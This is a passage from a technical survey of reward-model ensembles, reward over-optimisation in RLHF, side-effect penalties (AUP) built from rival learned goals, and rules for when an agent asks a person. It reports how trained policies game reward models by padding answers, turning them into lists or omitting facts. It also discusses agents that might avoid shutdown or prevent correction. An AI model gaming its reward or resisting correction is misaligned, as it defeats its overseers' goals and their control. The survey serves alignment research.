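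| B | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

The mean favours A, and the two cautious rules favour B.

Coste and colleagues borrowed a method from Gao, Schulman and Hilton for measuring true quality without human raters. A large "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, takes the raters' place. It labels the comparisons used to train the smaller reward models and later scores the policy's answers. In one version, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. Each ensemble had five reward models that started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data. Only the random seed for fine-tuning differed, which changed the starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples.

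With reward models of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With the flipped labels, they improved it by up to about 75%, but of the three, only the mean then showed over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

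Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation. But they measured quality by the gold model's scores, so if that model had itself learned to score long answers higher, padding would have counted as an improvement.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, later showed that the three rules are related. They imagine an adversary who may shift belief towards the more pessimistic reward models but pays a price β for doing so. The resulting score is

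−β ln[ (1/k) Σ exp(−rᵢ/β) ].

The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For answer A, setting β to 1 gives −0.42. The variance penalty, by contrast, can produce a result below every reward model's score. With λ = 2, it would give answer A −6, although the lowest score from any reward model was −2.

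### Varying the pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons to study how much the origin of reward models matters. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

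These models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. On summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed more when picking the best of 64 summaries. A model gave its own pick an average score of 2.88, while reward models from the same pretraining run gave that pick 2.63 and those from other runs gave it 2.35. Comparison with models from the same run therefore revealed less than half as much excess in the score as comparison with models from other runs. Two models from the same run picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two from different runs.

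An ensemble gains more from varying the pretraining seed than from varying only the fine-tuning seed. The summary chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat one from the original policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. For dialogue, with 32 answers to choose from, the corresponding figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

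The difference was much larger when the policy trained by reinforcement learning against the smallest reward models. The table gives the average quality of the policy's dialogue answers, scored by a larger reward model. A smaller KL penalty lets the policy optimise harder.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds, averaged | Five pretraining seeds, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
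| 0.100 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.050 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, quality collapsed. With different pretraining seeds, it also fell in the end, but later and much less.

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. As a check, Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to compare answers. PaLM 2 also rated the answers obtained with ensembles above those obtained with single reward models, but its comparisons revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model had.

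The cautious rules did not help much here. For summaries, taking the lowest of the five scores gave a win rate of 88.3%, against 90.0% for the mean. Hahami and colleagues suggest that taking the lowest score does badly when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike, because it ignores all the others.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits that no ensemble kept the policies from acquiring. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparisons were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In one summarisation task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the source. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

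The preference for lists is especially informative because it did not appear in the comparisons. The reward models must have got it from something else they shared, such as their architecture or the kind of text they were pretrained on. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data. The ensemble then shows no uncertainty about the very answers the policy has learned to produce.

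Afrin and Shihab give this problem a simple mathematical form. Suppose the error of each of J reward models, or judges, is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all of them and each uⱼ is independent. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

If both parts of the error have a variance of 1, averaging five judges reduces the error's variance from 2 to 1.2, and no number of judges can reduce it below 1. The shared error c does not affect how much the judges disagree, and Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can recover it from the scores alone. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as if long answers really were that much better. Choosing between these two explanations requires evidence from outside the ensemble, just as choosing between the animal and the background does.

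In their tests with small models, a panel of four judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. At the correlation this implies, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. These estimates may be too low, because another learned model measured quality, and any noise in its measurements looks like an error that all the judges share. In a separate test on school mathematics problems with known answers, five judges together chose slightly better answers than a single judge did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores clearly beat taking the mean.

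Judges from different developers can also fail together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward averaged over four language-model judges from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. One of the judges was the model being trained, so the panel was not fully independent of it, but the other three were fixed and did not prevent the decline.

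*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models can reduce reward hacking. Its bound depends on how close the average comes to the true reward, and adding more models with the same bias will not bring the average closer.

### Uncertainty as a trigger

Uncertainty can also help decide which comparisons to pass from a small reward model to a stronger one. Xu and colleagues sent the comparisons with uncertain predictions to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it gives a verdict. They trained the reward model on only 6,766 comparisons. It read both answers together and estimated the difference between their scores, which avoids the arbitrary constant that each prompt's scores can contain.

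They measured uncertainty with a single model instead of an ensemble, and their measure grew with the distance between a new pair of answers and the training data. This addresses the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues identified, because an answer can be far from the data even if every reward model gives it the same score.

| Comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
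|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| 42.5% or 44.1%, at random | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| 42.5% or 44.1%, the most uncertain | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| All | 92.3% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty measure therefore identified many of the comparisons on which the larger model's help was useful. The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues trained a policy this way. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions, rose from 28.1% to 29.8% when the uncertainty measure selected 18.3% of comparisons to send to the larger model, and to 28.5% when about as many were chosen at random. The method also relies on the larger model being right, and that model too may favor certain styles.

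*GARDO* (2025) trains image generators to optimise a single reward model and uses several reward models only to estimate uncertainty. It applies a KL penalty only to selected images.

### Choosing among heads with a few comparisons

These methods treat disagreement as a sign of error. Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn, two of the researchers behind DivDis, took a different view with a method called Hypothesis Reweighting, or HyRe. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) treat the members of an ensemble as different valid readings of the same preferences, so that averaging them may drown out the right one. HyRe works as follows:

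1. The developer attaches 100 small heads to one reward model. Each head includes a fixed network with random parameters, whose output is added to the part that learns. This helps to keep the heads different.
2. All the heads train on the same large set of general comparisons.
3. Someone labels N comparisons from the new user or task.
4. If head k gets Lₖ of these wrong, its weight becomes exp(−Lₖ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all heads.
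5. The weighted average of the heads scores new answers. None of their parameters change.

If three heads make 0, 1 and 3 errors on five comparisons, HyRe gives them weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. A KWIK learner would discard a head after one error, but HyRe only reduces its weight, so a single bad label does little harm. Counting errors also worked better than the usual training loss, under which one confident mistake can almost eliminate a head.

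The extra heads add 0.03% to the parameter count of a 2-billion-parameter model. The next table gives RewardBench accuracy for two sizes of reward model.

| Reward model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one head | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 comparison per task | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 5 comparisons per task | 88.5% | 94.7% |
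| HyRe, 10 comparisons per task | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best possible weights, found with the test labels | 93.1% | 97.2% |

The gains over the original models are small. At the smaller model size, using one labelled comparison made the result worse, and five only restored the accuracy lost by adding the heads. Each of the benchmark's 27 sets of comparisons also needs its own labels, which increases the total required. When HyRe used 16 labelled examples to choose among summaries, its win rate against a random choice was 63.5%, compared with 61.4% for equal weights.

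On four text and image datasets in which the inputs had changed but people's preferences had not, HyRe did no better than weighting its heads equally. Lee and colleagues suggest that none of the heads had learned what those tasks required. Unlike DivDis, HyRe has no loss term that makes the heads disagree, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the heads could all converge on the same function.

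### Different goals or noisy copies

Averaging the members of an ensemble should work better than choosing among them if they are noisy copies of one reward model, but worse than choosing the right one if they reward different goals. By this test, Coste's and Eisenstein's ensembles look mostly like noisy copies. Hahami and colleagues likewise infer from the success of the variance penalty that the scores in practical ensembles tend to form a single cluster. Two distinct goals would often produce two clusters, though five scores are too few to show this reliably.

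HyRe's heads are harder to classify, since choosing among them did help. On one set of requests for offensive content, the best head was always right and the worst always wrong, possibly because one rewarded refusing and the other rewarded complying. But the best and worst heads were also 77 to 88 percentage points apart on programming tasks, where correctness does not depend on anyone's values. Much of the variation among the heads is therefore probably error.

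A test with two conflicting goals gives clearer evidence. One set of comparisons rewards helpful answers and another rewards harmless ones. A reward model fine-tuned for helpfulness got 73.0% of the helpfulness comparisons right but only 32.6% of the harmlessness comparisons, where it usually preferred the more harmful answer. A model fine-tuned for harmlessness got 73.3% of the harmlessness comparisons right. The ensemble with equal weights got 50.9% of them right, and reweighting it with harmlessness labels raised this only to 57.7%. The 100 heads evidently contained no good version of the harmlessness goal, even though developers would certainly want that goal among their candidates.

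Ensembles that take less compute to train probably offer even less variety. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten heads, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, on a frozen language model. The heads share the same features and can differ only in how they weigh them. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that also adjusted the body of the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of simple heads.

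The best evidence of different goals comes from reward models built on different language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used reward models to score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of the models on the same comparisons, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower.

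Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models narrowed as the researchers added comparisons and had largely closed at about 100,000. Models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. A gap also remained between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model. Larger underlying language models differed more in this respect, so the problem may not disappear with scale.

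These reward models are rival hypotheses because they fit the same comparisons but differ consistently on questions the comparisons leave open. However, their differences come from pretraining and do not necessarily occur where the developer's intention is unclear. For example, a Llama model and a Gemma model may rank freedom and love differently but still both overrate long answers.

None of these ensembles was trained to disagree on unlabelled examples, as DivDis and ACE heads are. The policy's own answers could serve as those examples, because over-optimisation produces long, poor answers, which a reward for length and a reward for quality would score differently. Such answers may be rare early in training and common later, so the mix rate would change as the policy learned.

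## Using rival hypotheses as auxiliary goals

An agent that has learned several candidate goals could use them as the auxiliary goals in attainable utility preservation (AUP). It would pursue one goal, and AUP would penalize it for changing how well it could pursue the others. Each rival hypothesis is a candidate for what the designer meant, whereas random auxiliary goals often have little to do with what the designer cares about.

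Nobody appears to have published such a system, though researchers have tested its parts separately. Armstrong and colleagues learned two reward functions for CoinRun, but their agent either maximised the average of the two or asked a person, and it had no penalty for side effects. Turner and colleagues suggested using Q-values from relevant earlier tasks, which a designer would have to choose. Shah and colleagues proposed representing all the functions that do well in training and deferring to people where the functions disagree, which leaves open how the agent should act until someone answers.

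### The nearest relatives

Recent methods for avoiding side effects differ mainly in what they try to preserve. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ estimates how reversible an action is, so it treats all irreversible actions alike, whatever they destroy. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) is closer to AUP. It penalises the average loss across several Q-functions, but these come from situations the agent imagines, not from rival readings of its training data. Overman and Bayati replace AUP's Q-values with overseers' scores and adjust λ according to observed mistakes. Nayebi's results about an AUP-like term apply to any auxiliary goals that differ enough from the agent's other goals, so learned hypotheses might qualify.

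*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) presents the most similar idea, a method for making an agent consider others. The agent has a finite set of possible value functions, with a probability for each. These may belong to different people or be rival guesses about one person. When the agent finishes its task, it receives extra reward based on how good the resulting situation is according to those functions. A robot cook, for example, would clean up and leave some milk for the next person. But the agent is given the value functions and does not learn them from ambiguous data.

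### Joining the parts

An agent for a game like CoinRun could combine the two methods as follows:

1. **Train the heads.** As in the CoinRun experiment, the heads learn from rewarded and unrewarded situations, and a diversity loss separates them on unlabelled images from new levels. Each head outputs the probability that a situation brings a reward.
2. **Turn each head into a reward function.** The agent gets 1 the first time a head's probability passes a threshold, such as 0.9, and nothing otherwise.
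3. **Learn a Q-function for each reward function.** The agent can practise on the new levels with these learned rewards, so it needs no real ones.
4. **Penalise changes.** The agent pays the usual AUP penalty, with the heads' Q-functions in place of those for random goals.
5. **Choose a primary goal.** The agent maximises its primary reward minus this penalty.

The threshold in the second step matters because small errors accumulate. Suppose the reward were the head's probability at every step, and a head gave ordinary screens a probability of 1%. With a discount of 0.996 per step, standing still forever would earn 0.01/(1 − 0.996) = 2.5, which is more than the coin is worth.

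The fifth step is hard because the new levels contain no real rewards, so the primary goal must also come from the heads. The designer could use the head that ordinary training would have found, or the average of all the heads.

### A one-way drop

Suppose the agent stands on a ledge, with the coin somewhere behind it and the wall far ahead. It can reach the wall quickly by jumping down a drop that it can't climb back up, or it can take a slower route from which it could still turn back. The primary goal, reaching the wall quickly, gives a reward of 1 for the drop and 0.8 for the slower route. For simplicity, each route counts as a single action.

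The two heads represent "reach the wall" and "get the coin", and put less weight on speed than the primary goal does. Their attainable utilities are:

| Head | After the drop | After the slow route | After waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the wall | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Get the coin | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The drop changes the first value by 0.1 and the second by 0.9, so the penalty is 1.0 before scaling. The scale is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. With λ at 0.67, the drop scores 1 − 0.67 × 1.0/1.8 = 0.63. The agent takes the slow route, which changes neither value and so keeps its full score of 0.8.

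The result depends on the second head:

| Second head | Its values (drop, slow route, waiting) | Penalty / scale | Score of the drop | Score of the slow route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 0, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.0/1.8 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Also means "reach the wall" | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2/1.8 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Meaningless | 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2/1.0 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The agent avoids the drop only if one head has learned the coin. With the penalty in *Learning to Undo*, the agent would avoid the drop in all three cases, since an irreversible action has a Φ of 0 and the drop would score 0.33. This would protect the coin even if no head has learned it, but the agent would also avoid every harmless drop.

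### Four rules for one choice

The agent could use the same two heads without AUP by maximising their average or by planning for the worst case. How well these rules work depends on whether the agent has time after the slow route to both fetch the coin and reach the wall. In some levels it has time for only one.

The remaining alternative is AUP with random goals. If the drop rules out half of the 20 places where the agent could settle, the average attainable utility of a random goal falls only from 0.95 to 0.91, as in the earlier example, and the drop receives a penalty of 0.03.

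| Rule | Drop | Slow route, time for both goals | Slow route, time for one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the heads | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| AUP with rival heads | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUP with random goals | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. When there is time for both goals, every rule except AUP with random goals picks the slow route. When there is time for only one, the averaging agent takes the drop, because the drop guarantees 1.0 under one goal and the slow route guarantees only 0.9. The worst-case agent has no preference, because every fixed plan fails completely under one of the heads. If it could choose its goal at random after the slow route, its expected score would be 0.45 under each head, and it would prefer that route.

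AUP with rival heads picks the slow route either way because it evaluates each goal separately. It estimates how well the agent could still do if the goal turned out to be the coin, and how well if it turned out to be the wall. Both estimates can be high even if the agent could never achieve both goals.

Random goals would favour the slow route only if the penalty were at least 30% of the scale, which in this example means the drop would have to put 18 of the 20 places out of reach. The designer could instead raise λ above 4.4, but an AUP agent with λ above 1 already will not finish any task whose completion ends the episode. Random goals probably worked in the early gridworlds partly because the safe routes there were only slightly slower.

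However, AUP protects an option without pursuing it. The agent in this example keeps the coin within reach but goes to the wall. If the coin was the real goal and nobody corrects the agent, it fails as an ordinary agent would, whereas an averaging agent with enough time would have collected the coin. An AUP agent with the wall as its primary goal would therefore probably do worse than Armstrong's prudent agent on the original CoinRun test, which involves no correction.

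Using the average as the primary goal and the heads as auxiliary goals would combine these strengths. When there is time for only one goal, the drop scores 0.13 (0.50 − 0.37) and the slow route scores 0.45. When there is time for both, the average also gives the agent a reason to fetch the coin.

Even then, the protection may not last. If the agent later reaches a fork where going to the wall means losing the coin, the penalty is 0.67 × 0.9/1.8, or about 0.34. This is less than either route is worth, so the agent will accept it and commit to one route unless something else makes it stop.

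AUP can also protect goals that are exact opposites, which would cancel out if averaged. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, tested this in two of the early gridworlds. They let an agent act for ten steps, then told it the true goal and measured its total return. When the true goal penalised the side effect, AUP scored 472 points more than an ordinary agent in one gridworld and 495 more in the other. When they reversed the true goal, AUP scored only 2 and 20 points less.

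### How likely an answer has to be

The same paper gives the best theoretical support for using rival hypotheses as auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that doesn't know which of several reward functions is the true one but will find out later. They compare the agent to an empty restaurant, which should be ready to cook a range of dishes because no one knows what the next customer will order.

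Let p be the chance at each step that a person reveals the true goal. Let R̄(s) be the average reward of situation s over the candidates, and V̄(s) the average of their attainable utilities there. Until the answer comes, the best policy is the one that maximises

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s),

with the discount factor γ reduced to (1 − p)γ. The first term rewards the agent for doing well on average now, and the second rewards it for being able to do well once it knows the goal. If the answer never comes, the agent can't do better than maximise the average. As p approaches 1, the attainable utilities come to dominate.

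In the level with time for only one goal, suppose a person reveals the goal with probability q after the agent has taken the slow route but before it has to commit. That route is then worth 0.9q + 0.45(1 − q), while the drop is still worth 0.5. The slow route is better if q is above 1/9, so even a fairly small chance of an answer justifies keeping both options open.

Turner and colleagues also write the solution in a form closer to AUP. The agent maximises the average reward minus p/(1 − p) times the average loss of attainable utility, compared with some default policy. This supports using the average reward as the primary goal. It also lets us interpret λ as p/(1 − p), so λ should be higher when people will probably answer soon. For example, λ is 0.11 if an answer is expected after about ten steps and 1 if it is expected after about two.

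The theory does not support every part of AUP. AUP penalises both gains and losses, whereas in the exact solution gains offset losses. AUP's behaviour also depends heavily on the default policy, which makes no difference to the exact solution. Turner and colleagues say that these choices remain "more of an art than a science". The theory also assumes that the person's answer arrives whatever the agent does, but they warn that a real agent rewarded for its own future abilities might prevent people from correcting it, or wander too far away for anyone to reach.

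### When the right goal is missing

Suppose the designer wanted a gem, but no head has learned that goal. If the gem is near the coin, a head for the coin will also protect the gem. If the gem is elsewhere, the two heads may not protect it. Thirty random goals cover more of the level, though each covers it weakly.

Adding random goals to the learned ones would not work. With 30 random goals like those in the example and the two good heads, the penalty is 2.3 and the scale 30.4, so the drop scores 0.95 and wins. The drop barely affects the random goals, and they outweigh the coin head. The designer would have to compute a separate penalty, with its own λ, for each group. The random goals could then guard against large losses of ability, while the heads protect the particular things the designer might want.

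### Heads outside their target data

The diversity loss shapes the heads only on the target data, but the Q-functions also depend on the heads' outputs in states far outside those data. In the CoinRun experiment, the target data covered only the start of 50 levels, so the heads' outputs may be arbitrary elsewhere. Afrin and Shihab note the same danger for language-model reward models once the policy has moved away from the reward models' training distribution.

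Q-learning makes this worse because it picks whatever scores highest. Suppose the coin head classifies a yellow rock at the bottom of the drop as a coin. The coin goal's estimated value is then also 0.9 after the drop. The penalty falls to 0.1, the drop scores 0.96, and the agent takes it. A single false coin anywhere below the ledge removes the protection, no matter how well the head detects real coins.

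One remedy would be to train a policy for each head in simulation, add the situations these policies reach to the target data and retrain the heads. This would give the heads more chances to score the rock differently, but it would not provide evidence that the rock is worthless. A person could also look at the situations each head scores highest.

### Scaling between heads

AUP's scaling does not correct for differences in reward size between heads. If the coin head's rewards were a tenth as large, its values would be 0, 0.09 and 0.09, and the drop would win with a score of 0.87.

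Adding a constant to the rewards can also change which action is chosen. If both heads gave an extra 0.01 reward at every step, as in the earlier example of small errors, each attainable utility would rise by 2.5. The differences would stay the same, but the scale would grow from 1.8 to 6.8. The drop would then score 0.90 and be chosen, although both heads still ranked every outcome correctly.

In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) combined several objectives using curves that give losses more weight than gains. They left every objective's scale at 1 and suggested that AUP's scaling could complement their method. However, AUP's scaling would not be enough for rival heads.

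The designer could instead divide each head's change by that head's own value for doing nothing, then average the results. The coin head would then count fully whatever its scale, and the drop would score 0.63 again. But a meaningless head with values of 0, 0.1 and 0.1 would also count fully. Its values nearly match those of the coin head with smaller rewards, so no rule that uses only the values can distinguish a meaningless head from a real goal on a small scale. Someone therefore has to inspect the heads or supply weights.

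Giving one person's interests a large weight can also harm others. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a garden. An agent loses 1 point for each step towards an exit, and Alice loses 20 if anyone walks on her flowers. If the agent gives Alice's interests a weight of 1, it walks round the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces another person, Bob, to take a longer route as well.

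### Penalties on helpful gains

AUP penalises gains to discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. With random goals this does little harm, because nobody wants those goals for their own sake. But a gain under a rival hypothesis may be what the designer wants. Suppose the coin is behind a locked door, so its attainable utility is 0, while the wall's is 0.9. Unlocking the door raises the coin's attainable utility to 0.9. The penalty equals the scale, so the agent loses 0.67 for making the designer's goal possible.

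Counting only losses would remove this penalty. In the original example, the drop would then score 0.67, so the agent would still take the slow route. Alamdari and colleagues describe such a rule, which compares each value at the end of the task with its value at the start and ignores improvements. They warn that an agent may still cause harm and then do just enough good to make up for it.

A rule that counts only losses also fails to protect the off-switch. Nayebi's design suggests a fix, which is to include an auxiliary utility that is 1 if the shutdown button works and 0 if it doesn't. Disabling the button is a loss under that goal, so the agent could count only losses for every goal and still have a reason to leave the button alone. The designer would have to identify the button correctly, though, and the agent might find other ways to avoid being switched off.

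### The cost of the Q-functions

Each hypothesis needs its own Q-function, and learning these functions can take a lot of training. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues spent a million steps on each one. More auxiliary goals also made the agent worse at its task:

| Auxiliary goals | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 29.6 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 3.77 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.27 |

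The agent with eight goals caused few side effects but achieved almost nothing. These goals came from a learned summary of the screen, so the result may not carry over to rival hypotheses, but it does suggest starting with two heads.

There are more efficient ways to learn many Q-functions. Turner and colleagues suggest learning them all from the same experience, while the agent trains on its main task. They also point out that the agent could learn only the difference in value between acting and doing nothing, which is enough to compute the unscaled penalty. Krakovna and colleagues used a single network that takes the goal as an input and estimates values for many goals. This suits goals such as "reach this state", which are easy to describe in an input. A learned head has no such description, though the network could receive an identifying number for each head.

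Using the heads' outputs directly would avoid Q-functions, but it would not show that the drop puts the coin out of reach. Neither head's goal is on the screen just after the drop or just after the slow route, so the outputs would be about the same in both cases. Detecting the loss requires predicting what the agent can still reach.

### An experiment

A first test could use small gridworlds in which a program can calculate every attainable utility exactly. The levels would contain one-way drops, a wall, a coin and a gem. In training, the coin and the gem would always be next to the wall. In the test levels they would be in random places, sometimes below a drop, so an agent that avoided every drop would lose reward. Some levels would leave time for only one goal.

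The experiment should compare the four rules, plus a version of AUP that uses the average as its primary goal. Each rule that uses hypotheses should run once with learned heads and once with the exact rewards for the coin and the wall. If AUP failed only with the learned heads, the problem would be the heads, but if it also failed with the exact rewards, the problem would be the penalty. A third run, with heads trained on shuffled labels, would show whether the content of the hypotheses mattered.

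After a set number of steps, the program would reveal the true goal and let the agent pursue it. Turner and colleagues call the resulting total return the delayed specification score. With an answer at step 10, it is

Σ γⁱR(sᵢ) for i from 0 to 9, plus γ¹⁰V*(s₁₀),

where R is the true reward and V* its attainable utility. In their own test with 1,000 random goals, AUP scored higher than an ordinary agent for 78% of the goals in one gridworld but only 49% in the other. They could not explain the difference, so a new experiment would need many kinds of level. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a useful standard, having compared agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments each.

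The true goal should vary between runs among the coin, the wall and the gem, which the learned heads may have missed. The answer should come at different times, and in some runs not at all. Averaging should do best in the runs without an answer, and AUP with rival heads should do best when the answer comes late enough for an early mistake to matter but before the agent has to commit. If it did no better there than AUP with random goals, learning the hypotheses would not be worth the extra work.

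A second stage would replace the exact calculations with trained networks. This could introduce a new ambiguity, because a network trained on the AUP reward might learn to avoid drops instead of learning to keep both goals attainable. The levels with the coin at the bottom would help distinguish the two. The procedurally generated gridworlds in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) would suit this stage, and the paper also provides a rival method. It proves that training for the highest average return can produce goal misgeneralisation, while minimising the worst-case expected regret (the shortfall from the best possible return) cannot. In its experiments, methods that choose training levels by regret were more robust than training on ordinary random levels, though they did not always find the policy the theory recommends.

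## Using disagreement to decide when to ask

An agent that keeps several goals attainable still needs someone to tell it which one to pursue. It can ask a person two kinds of question. In a selection query, it asks about an example on which its heads differ, to find out which hypothesis the trainer meant. In a handover, it asks the person to make a single decision that the agent might get badly wrong. In CoinRun, the agent might make a selection query by showing someone pictures of the coin and the wall and asking which one matters, or it might hand over a decision by stopping at a ledge and asking whether to jump.

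### What triggers a question

For a selection query, the agent can use the DivDis rule and ask about the unlabelled example on which its heads differ most. It has a reason to ask while two or more heads remain plausible and some example clearly separates them, for instance with one head above 90% and another below 10%. After the answer, it discards the heads that were wrong, as a KWIK learner would, or reduces their weight, as HyRe does, so one answer can guide all its later decisions.

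For a handover, disagreement between the heads matters only if it affects what the agent should do. Let wᵢ be the weight of head i, Qᵢ its Q-function, and a the action with the highest weighted average Q-value in situation s. A person who knows the real goal would take the best action for it, so handing over the decision gains on average

G = Σᵢ wᵢ · [ max_b Qᵢ(s,b) − Qᵢ(s,a) ].

The agent asks a question when G is larger than the penalty for asking. In the earlier ledge example, the drop scores 1.0 under the wall head and 0 under the coin head, while the slow route scores 0.9 under both. With equal weights, the agent prefers the slow route, and G is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. At a later fork, where the agent has time for only one goal, each direction scores 0.9 under one head and 0 under the other, so G is 0.45. If the penalty is 0.1, the agent passes the ledge without asking but asks at the fork.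 This assumes that someone will be available to answer at the fork.

After a handover, the agent does what the person chose. It may learn nothing about the goal from that choice, since someone who picks the slow route could want either the coin or the wall. At the fork, the agent can learn the goal from the choice, so it should also update its weights.

The rule depends on accurate weights. If the agent gave the coin head a weight of 1%, G at the fork would be 0.009 and the agent would not ask. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) finds the same weakness in a similar rule for language models. A small model estimates its chance of success from its own uncertainty and passes the task to a stronger model when that has higher expected utility. In simulations, this rule failed when the estimates were badly calibrated.

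### How many labels a choice takes

Lee and colleagues derived a bound on the number of labels needed to choose among the heads of DivDis. Let N be the number of heads, Δ the gap between the error rates of the best and second-best heads on the target data, and δ the acceptable risk of choosing wrongly. It is enough to label m randomly chosen target examples, where

m ≥ (2/Δ²) · ln(2N/δ).

With that many labels, every head's measured error rate is probably within Δ/2 of its true error rate, so the best head also has the lowest measured error rate. For two heads, a gap of 0.5 and a 5% risk, the formula gives 8 × ln 80 = 35.06, which rounds up to 36 labels.

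| Heads | Gap in error rate | Random labels for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 36 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 67 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 877 |

The number of labels needed to pick the right head depends heavily on the accuracy gap between heads and very little on how many heads there are. If one head is always right and its rival is wrong wherever the two concepts conflict, the gap equals the mix rate, which is the share of examples where they conflict. When conflicts are rare, choosing examples at random therefore requires many labels.

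The bound is pessimistic in that case, because the developer only needs the sample to include one conflict. At a mix rate of 50%, five random labels include at least one conflict 97% of the time. At 10%, it takes 29 labels to reach 95%. A developer who picks an example on which two heads disagree needs only one correct label, provided the better head is right about that example. In the experiment with digits joined to cars and trucks, Lee and colleagues found the better head with one such label, while random labelling worked with 32.

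People also make mistakes. If a person mislabels one in ten of the examples on which two heads disagree, choosing a head from a single label gives the wrong one 10% of the time, while going by the majority of three labels does so only 2.8% of the time. If the person mislabels one in five, it takes seven labels to bring the risk below 5%. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent. More labels won't help if the person is misled in the same way every time.

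### Confident mistakes

Many methods request a label when a single model is uncertain. Yudkowsky pointed out about the tank classifier that such a rule skips the cases the model gets confidently wrong. For instance, a classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them will be confidently wrong about a waterbird on land, so the rule will not request a label for it. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) have since measured the size of this problem in *Active Learning of Robust Models*.

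Their remedy is to average the model's uncertainty over all the pictures from each source, such as a camera, region or hospital, and request labels mainly from the sources where the average is highest. In one test, they used coloured digits from four sources. Colour predicted the label in three, and the correlation was reversed in the fourth, which held 10% of the pictures. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach a given worst-group accuracy.

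| Pictures chosen for labelling | 60% accuracy | 70% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
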